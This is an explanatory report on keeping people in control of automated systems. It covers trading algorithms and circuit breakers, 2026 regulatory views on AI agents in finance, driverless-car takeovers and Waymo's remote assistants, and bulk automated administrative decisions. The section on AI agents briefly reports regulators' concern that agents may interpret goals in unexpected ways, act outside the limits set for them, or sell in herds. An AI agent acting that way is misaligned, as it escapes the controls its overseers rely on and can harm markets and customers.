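"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" compares the E-mini contract in Chicago with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Over a minute the two prices move almost exactly together, but over a millisecond they hardly move together at all, because one has to change first. In the gap before the other follows, a fast firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011, while the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Faster machines raised the speed a firm needed to take the opportunity, but didn't use it up. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between the two cities, at a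 reported cost of $300 million, to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

In a made-up example, two firms compete for a prize of £10 million a year, and a faster link costs £3 million. If neither buys the link, they split the prize and get £5 million each. If only one buys it, that firm wins the whole prize and keeps £7 million after paying for the link, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the prize and keep £2 million each. Each firm does better by buying the link whatever its rival does, so both buy it and end up £3 million worse off than if neither had.

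The economists' own model shows who pays. When news changes a security's value, a market maker's old quote is briefly wrong. The market maker tries to cancel it while other firms try to trade against it, which traders call sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so with N equally fast firms the market maker escapes only once in N. Let s be the spread, J the size of the jump in value, λ₁ the rate at which ordinary investors arrive and λ₂ the rate at which news arrives. An investor pays the market maker half the spread, and a sniper gains J − s/2 whenever J is larger than s/2. Firms are equally willing to quote or to snipe when

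λ₁ × s/2 = λ₂ × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2].

The left side is what investors pay through the spread, and the right side is everything snipers can win. N cancels out because a market maker loses the race (N − 1) times in N and, by quoting, also gives up the one chance in N it would have had as a sniper. The speed of the machines doesn't appear either, so in this model making every machine faster doesn't narrow the spread. If new firms can enter freely, the firms together spend the whole prize on speed.

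### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then matches them all at one price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

On today's exchanges, a firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals wins every race against them. In a batch auction held every 100 milliseconds, its lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, a thousandth of the time, when the rivals' messages would miss the auction. If several firms reach the same auction with orders for the same stale quote, they have to outbid each other, which moves the price towards the new value and leaves little profit in sniping the quote.

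In *Experiments in high-frequency trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) compared the two designs in a laboratory. Under batch auctions, participants sniped less, spent less on speed and faced lower trading costs. These results support the theory's logic, but the laboratory markets were small and had only one exchange, whereas real shares trade on many.

If a single exchange adopts batches while its rivals trade continuously, its prices may lag by up to a tenth of a second, and traders who want an immediate deal can go elsewhere. Exchanges also earn money from the race for speed by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' machines beside their own. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that this income makes exchanges unwilling to end the race. A regulator could require all of them to change together, but it would then have to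 choose the interval and take responsibility for any mistake, which would affect the whole market. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches for years, most recently every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

Another objection is that the savings are too small to justify redesigning the market. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that races cost about half a basis point of the value traded, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. They estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. An individual saver would barely notice the difference, but the total is large given how little the races produce.

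Batch auctions held every 100 milliseconds would remove one reason for buying faster machines, but they would not bring people back into the loop, because a person needs twice that long just to react to a light. For a person to consider each order, the intervals would have to last minutes.

### Limits, kill switches and halts

Since nobody can approve each order, firms and exchanges rely on controls that people set beforehand or use on many orders at once.

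A pre-trade limit rejects an order before it reaches the exchange. These limits usually cover an order's size and value, its distance from the current price, the number of messages a program may send per second and the firm's total exposure. US rules have required brokers to have such controls since 2011, and European rules since 2018. Knight and Citigroup were therefore already required to have effective limits when their trading errors occurred. At Knight, the relevant limit was not connected to anything, and at Citigroup, a click could override part of it. Citigroup's working limits instantly blocked the other $255 billion of its basket.

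It is hard to say how often limits succeed, because a failure costs millions and leads to a public report, while firms usually record a blocked order only in their own logs. The published cases therefore make limits look worse than they are, and are better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they work.

European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch, which cancels a firm's waiting orders and stops new ones. The switch doesn't undo trades already made, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought before somebody pressed it. Someone also has to notice the problem and be willing to stop a profitable business on a suspicion, unless the firm sets the switch to trigger automatically when losses reach a set limit.

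US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. Unlike the five-second pause of 2010, a 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news, telephone each other and change their programs' settings before trading resumes.

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the following year that the halts had worked as intended and that traders had not rushed to sell as prices neared the threshold. China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. Both halts took effect on the first trading day and again three days later, when the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. The authorities suspended the system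 at once. The two thresholds were so close that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

Halts in single shares can also make prices elsewhere harder to work out. After 2010, US regulators introduced five-minute pauses for any share whose price leaves a set band. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 such pauses in 471 shares and funds, most of them funds. Market makers price a fund from the shares it contains, so they have less information when some of those shares have stopped trading or the fund itself is repeatedly halted. Halts seem to help most when they are rare, cover everything that depends on the same prices, and last long enough for people to act.

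### AI agents in 2026

The programs in all these cases followed fixed instructions, even when the instructions were wrong. Firms have since begun to use AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October, covers firms' use of agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

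Another 14% planned to deploy agents within a year, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting such plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Legal 500 points out that these figures describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. The figures are also self-reported, and a firm may honestly count an agent as decision support when its staff approve everything it recommends.

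The survey asked about AI agents, so its figures don't mean that people place the trades. Conventional algorithms have sent orders without individual approval for decades, including at cautious firms that don't let AI agents do so.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, set out the regulators' worry most fully on 30 June 2026 in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She accepted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought that this could change quickly. If many agents respond in the same way to the same event, they could sell together and deepen a fall in the market. Lewis Silkin reports that three companies account for 54% of firms' reported relationships with suppliers of AI models, which gives this concern some basis. But two agents built on the same model may have different instructions and data,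 so they will not necessarily behave alike. The Bank of England is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets and find out which features of an agent's design produce herding.

Breeden also said that relying on a person in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested considering safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This approach is not new to trading in principle, because people stopped approving individual orders long ago, but agents make it harder to set the limits. A risk manager can read an execution algorithm's instructions and work out the worst it could do, whereas an agent that plans its own steps may act in a way the limits don't cover.

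On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft proposed 12 voluntary practices for firms and listed several forms of human oversight they could choose between. One was human approval of every decision, which the FSB said might be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Another was a kill switch to disable algorithmic trading. Firms that let agents carry out financial transactions could require one or two people to approve those above a certain value, and could deny agents direct access to payment systems. The FSB also advised firms to investigate staff who approve everything an agent recommends.

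The FSB published the final version on 15 October. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent's abilities can also change if it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to passages quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm's triggers may therefore no longer suit its agent if the firm doesn't update them.

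The older failures show how such triggers can fail. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a rule that sent large transactions to a person would probably have caught none of them. Only a limit on the running total would have worked. At Citigroup, the system issued 711 warnings that required human approval, and the person approved the order. The draft's proposal to require a second approver is stronger, if that person sees the order's total value instead of the same list of warnings.

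Officials disagree about whether this needs new rules. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took this as a possible break with the Bank's long-held view that existing frameworks were sufficient. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued that delegating to agents who may not do what one wants is an old problem. According to Legal 500, he stressed governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules, and did not call for new regulation. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If firms report the bad orders that their limits stopped, as well as the ones that got through, regulators will be much better able to judge which limits work.

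## Vehicles and the seconds a driver needs

An exchange can halt trading while people work out what went wrong, but there is no time for that in a car at motorway speed. If the driving software fails, either the driver or another system in the car has to take over within seconds, depending on the design. Sometimes a person in an office hundreds of miles away helps.

### Who responds when the system fails

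SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The levels differ mostly in who must respond when the system fails or meets something it can't handle, and how soon.

| Level | What the system does | Who must respond | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or acts for a moment, as in emergency braking | The driver | At once |
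| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | At once |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | At once, perhaps with no warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The driver, when the car asks | Within seconds |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system | No person has to be ready |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system | No person has to be ready |

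At level 2 a car may steer itself for hours, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and is therefore on the loop. A level 3 driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. At level 4 the system must be able to reach a fallback state by itself, called a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping at the side of the road.

The levels don't measure how well a car drives. A slow shuttle on a fixed campus route can be level 4, while a car that handles much harder roads stays at level 2 because its driver has to supervise it. Product names aren't a reliable guide to the level either. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on driverless-car companies from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving that requires constant supervision.

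### What a takeover costs in metres

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it sounds an alarm because it can't handle the road ahead. If the driver needs 2.7 seconds to take over, the car covers

30 × 2.7 = 81 metres

before the driver has done anything. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres, so the car needs about 145 metres to stop. At half the speed it would need about 57.

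The 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 129 studies. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a film while the simulated car drives itself. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. The mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives the same figures. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 21 metres in the shortest of these times and 594 metres in the longest.

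The 2.72 seconds is an average of averages. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses the data, describes 519 values, each the mean for one condition in one study. A mean doesn't show how long the slow drivers take. If half the drivers in a study take one second and the other half take five, the mean is three, but a car that allows three seconds gives half of them too little time.

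Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or tablet, when they were looking away from the road, and when the warning was only visual. They responded faster in urgent situations and after they had already done one takeover in the experiment. The effect of practice is a problem for carmakers, because drivers who rarely have to take over get little of it. Response times also varied more when the mean was longer, so conditions that slow the average driver make some drivers very slow.

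Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied handovers that weren't urgent. Twenty-six people drove a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour, with and without something to read, and the car prompted them at random moments to take back control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they weren't reading and 6.1 when they were. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel 771 metres during the slowest response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites the long tail of slow responses as a reason to report the full distribution and not only a typical value. But the study measured how long people take at their own pace, and some could surely have been faster.

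A driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is on the road. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Many experiments measure only the time until the driver first moves the wheel or a pedal, so a takeover time of 2.7 seconds may not include all the time needed to understand and decide.

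Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where drivers are in no physical danger. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. The 81-metre figure is therefore a reasonable illustration, but it would be a poor basis for a design rule.

International rules for level 3 cars allow considerably more time than the average. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, gives the driver at least ten seconds after a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 30 metres per second, the car must drive safely for 300 metres in that time. The system must also brake or swerve for sudden hazards without waiting for the driver. So even at level 3, the system handles the shortest emergencies, and the driver takes over at points the system can foresee, such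 as a motorway exit or the edge of the area it can drive in.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

A level 2 system does not give the driver ten seconds to take over. It may fail without detecting the failure, so the driver can respond in time only if already watching the road.

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people can keep watching for something rare. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. The task was easy and nothing distracted them, but they missed about one double step in six during the first half hour and more than one in four after that.

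In later experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed faults, which the participants were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing between high and low. People who only watched the gauges caught most of the missed faults in both cases, so the problem arose when people had something else to do, much as a driver with a phone does.

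These were laboratory tasks, with far more failures per hour than a modern car produces, so the results probably overstate how well drivers monitor automation. Someone who has seen the car handle the same road 200 times has good reason to expect it to do so again, and looking away usually has no consequences.

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. One of those parts is watching for failures, which even a motivated person can't do well for much more than half an hour when little happens. Another is taking over, which requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong. But skill fades without practice, and operators get less practice as automation improves.

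Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where operators often have minutes to act and colleagues beside them. A driver usually has neither. She thought that when a failure develops too fast for people to respond, designers must provide a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Removing the driver, or keeping one who is awake

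Applied to cars, her argument is that a system that drives well makes its driver inattentive, and an inattentive driver can't take over in the time a sudden failure allows. So the system has to cope with such failures alone, and once it can, the driver adds little to safety in an emergency.

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, gave up on features that relied on drivers to take over in dangerous situations after early tests showed users napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, described the tests to reporters in 2017.

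The argument for removing the driver depends on the system being able to handle failures alone, and vigilance research can't establish that. If the system can't handle them, removing the driver leaves it without even a poor backup. A driver who catches only a third of the system's errors still prevents some crashes.

Carmakers can also make the driver a better backup. A camera can track the driver's eyes and trigger an alarm if the driver looks away from the road for too long, and the car can slow down if the driver doesn't respond. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres during a five-second look at a phone, so detecting long glances is worthwhile even though the camera can't detect whether a driver who faces forward is thinking about the road.

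Partial automation can also reach many more cars. In a hypothetical example, a monitored system prevents 5% of serious crashes in ten million private cars, while driverless technology prevents 90% in 3,000 taxis that each travel six times as far. If all these vehicles would otherwise crash equally often per mile, the monitored system prevents about 30 times as many crashes. A country that waited for driverless cars could lose many lives in the meantime.

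It is less certain that partial automation prevents even 5%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, has found that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning roughly halves the rate at which cars hit others from behind. But in 2024 it reported that it had no convincing evidence that systems that continuously steer and control speed improve safety. That year it also rated 14 such systems on their safeguards against driver inattention, and gave 11 its lowest grade.

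Those two results fit the vigilance experiments. With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine monitors for a rare event, which machines do well. At Level 2, the machine drives and the person has to monitor it. The reply is therefore more convincing for features that leave the person driving than for those that require the person to supervise.

### What a remote assistant can do

A driverless car still meets situations its software can't resolve, such as an unusual road closure, so robotaxi companies employ remote assistants. The car sends its camera images and a question, such as whether a traffic light is working or which way to go round a parked lorry. An assistant in an operations centre answers, and the car's software decides whether it can safely follow the advice.

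In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their driverless vehicles use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck must remain safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo wrote that its requests for assistance "aren't designed to help the [autonomous vehicle] with real-time collision avoidance".

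Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for remote assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 9 metres while its picture reaches a US assistant and the answer comes back, or 15 metres if the assistant is abroad. If the assistant needs three seconds to look and choose, the car travels another 90 metres. A driver in the car may already have been watching the road, but the assistant first sees the scene when the request arrives.

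Markey's office stresses network delays, warning in its report that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. An assistant's thinking time is many times longer than the difference in delay between a centre in Michigan and one in the Philippines, so a faster network would not enable assistants to prevent collisions.

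Some assistants can move a car, but only slowly:

- Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour. When it wrote to Markey, the company had never used the tool outside training.
- Tesla's letter described more direct control. As a last resort, an operator may drive the car by remote control, starting from 2 miles per hour or less and going no faster than 10.

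Waymo told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants worked in the Philippines. Tesla gave no staff numbers. These figures are from February and March 2026, and Waymo's fleet grew to about 4,500 cars by November.

Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often cars request help and how long each answer takes. None of the seven companies disclosed how often assistants intervene, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. That may be true, but Waymo also withheld the number of answers that changed what a car did, a count that would avoid this objection.

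An assistant can also make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt.

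Every company had assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice. His office says the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does, at least for advice about what the car's sensors are detecting. A car whose sensors detect a cyclist can reject a path that would hit the cyclist. But if the car requests help because its software cannot determine with confidence what the bus is doing, it has much less information to check the answer against. The case is weak evidence for the office's other concern, about overseas staff, because this assistant worked in the United States.

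### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But in some cases a car first sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer, which kept a person in the loop for that decision.

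Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the first traffic signals failed around noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests to its assistants rose far above normal. The assistants fell behind, and cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. Over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

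In a different account, the county transportation authority, SFCTA, said staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also said over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had fewer than that in the area, so the figure is probably the number of stops.

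KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. So when the assistants fell behind, people blocked by the stopped cars couldn't easily reach anyone at the company either.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a backlog builds up. Suppose 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, each request takes one minute, and 70 assistants are free:

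| Minutes since the requests | Cars with an answer | Cars without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 230 |
| 2 | 140 | 160 |
| 3 | 210 | 90 |
| 4 | 280 | 20 |
| 5 | 300 | 0 |

The last 20 cars wait four minutes before an assistant looks at their requests. The average wait for an answer is 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and 230 of the 300 cars stand still for at least two minutes, which counts as a stoppage under the commission's rule. With 300 assistants, every car would be moving after one minute.

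In a blackout the next signal is probably dark too. If each car drives for two minutes and then has to ask again, the queue never clears. The assistants can answer 70 requests a minute, which keeps only 140 cars moving at any time. Of the other 160 cars, 70 have an assistant looking at their request and 90 are waiting for one. More than half the fleet is stopped, although no request is hard and every assistant is working without a break.

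The numbers in this example are invented apart from the 70 assistants, and Waymo's real staffing that evening isn't public. The example still shows why a staffing ratio that works on a normal day can fail. Cars usually get stuck at different times for unrelated reasons, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. A company needs few assistants for an average day, so staffing for a blackout means paying many more to sit idle the rest of the time.

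Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since signals had been dark for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo could have taken cars off the road earlier. But the software made the cars depend on assistants. Waymo says it chose the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars.

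Stopping and waiting is a sensible fallback for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed, since its passengers are probably safe. It is less sensible when hundreds of cars share the same streets, because each stopped car obstructs others. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. When this happens, an assistant who tells one car how to proceed may achieve nothing until somebody moves the car in front.

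Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. The company can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. One person's decision about the district then replaces hundreds of confirmations, which is a much better use of a small staff. The risk is at junctions that differ from the rest, such as one where a police officer is directing traffic.

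### How the crash rates compare

The blackout shows that driverless cars can get in the way without hitting anyone. The published evidence suggests that they crash less than human drivers do, though most of it comes from Waymo.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that over its first 127 million driverless miles it had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports the company's more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

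In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers described how they compared the company's first 56.7 million miles with human driving. They calculated the human crash rate from police reports and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, because Waymo must report even minor ones.

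Both adjustments are reasonable, and without the second the comparison would be unfair to Waymo. But the size of the second adjustment is an estimate, and it matters most for minor injuries, because serious crashes usually reach the police. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Beating that average makes the roads safer if robotaxi rides replace average driving, but it doesn't show that the car drives better than a sober professional in a modern vehicle.

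Deaths are too rare to compare with any confidence. The US road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of average driving would produce about one and a half deaths, and a company could have none or three by chance.

Outsiders can check part of this because companies report their crashes to the federal government. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed those reports and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because many more of its cars were on the road. Crash counts that ignore mileage can therefore make Waymo look worse than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes on California's list for 2026, up to 19 November. Those figures can't show whether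 Waymo drives worse than its competitors without each company's mileage and information about who caused each crash.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, while the company's model of a fully attentive human driver predicted an impact at about 14. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

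If the model is right, faster reactions bring a large benefit. But the model places the human driver in the same situation at the same moment, and an attentive driver who saw children and a crossing guard outside a school might already have slowed to 10 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at such times.

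### School buses and closed freeways

Crash rates also leave out dangerous acts that don't end in a crash. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo finished updating the cars' software in November and issued a recall for that correction in December, covering about 3,000 cars. The recall didn't require bringing the cars into a garage.

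On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked in 2,895 cars, because most of the known incidents came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The federal inquiry concerns whether Waymo can tell when it has fixed a known fault. This matters more for a fleet than for one driver, because every car the company owns can run the same program, so a fault can endanger many buses at once and a working fix can spread just as widely. The inquiry doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers, so it can't show that Waymo is worse. People pass school buses too, and in the Austin case of 12 January, the NTSB counted six vehicles that went past the bus, only one of them a Waymo.

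The freeway cases raise the same doubt. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and later resumed the service. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

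California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier ones. Waymo may return to the freeways once it shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

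Robotaxis can have a low overall crash rate and still be an imminent hazard in construction zones. These zones make up a tiny share of the miles a robotaxi drives, so even very bad behaviour there hardly changes the average. Workers stand a few metres from the traffic, and a car at freeway speed gives them almost no time to get out of the way. The 2025 comparison also covered only ordinary streets, so it is poor evidence about freeways. It supports running Waymo's cars without a driver in the conditions where the company collected the data. The DMV's order is consistent with this, since it still allows the cars to drive on city streets.

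Waymo went further than the order required and suspended freeway rides in every market. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already updated the cars for that problem but was still working on the freeway fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars.

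In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Their job is to watch a machine that rarely fails. An Uber test driver was failing to do that job when her car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Training and driver monitoring should help, as should knowing that catching errors is the whole job. But as the freeway software improves, the specialists will see fewer errors and find it harder to stay ready for the next one.

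## Claims, benefits and inspections decided in bulk

Few decisions in benefit offices, insurance companies and inspectorates are urgent. A person usually has time to read any particular file, such as a student grant application, but there aren't enough people to read them all. People therefore leave the control loop gradually, sometimes over decades, and for much of that time the rules still name a person as the decision-maker.

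### From sorting files to deciding them

Organisations that automate in bulk tend to go through four stages, though some skip one.

| Stage | What the machine does | What staff do | Staff's place in the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | Marks the doubtful files | Decide every case | In |
| Recommending | Proposes a decision in each case | Approve or reject each proposal | In |
| Deciding easy cases | Settles cases that meet fixed conditions | Decide the rest | Out for the easy cases |
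| Deciding by default | Settles every case | Examine a case only if someone objects | Out |

Each stage makes the next easier to introduce. To sort files, an office has to write down what makes a file doubtful, and a programmer can later turn that description into a rule for deciding. Once a program makes recommendations, managers can count how often staff agree with it. If staff agree 98% of the time, paying them to approve every case looks wasteful, even though some of that agreement may come from automation bias. At the last stage, staff examine a case only if the person affected objects, and some people won't know that they can.

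*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the Dutch student grants office through most of this sequence. Officials once judged each applicant personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

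The office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions. More students were applying, and automating one step forced staff to standardise the step before it. Printing decision letters by machine required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which required a form with standard questions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and an official pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' answers, the computer decided, and an official examined the case only if the student lodged an objection. From the late 1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves, so the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

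Bovens and Zouridis call the old office a street-level bureaucracy, because the officials who met the public had the discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through a computer that leaves them little to decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, they handle individual cases only when somebody complains, and most of the work is designing and linking computer systems.

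The Netherlands also automated speeding fines in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends a fixed fine. The law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

In both cases, the discretion to decide what the law's vague terms meant passed to the system designers and the lawyers who worked with them. The grants office's designers, for example, built one reading of the travel expense rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected it. Their reading had been applied to every student in the country, while an official who misreads a rule affects only the applicants whose cases that official handles.

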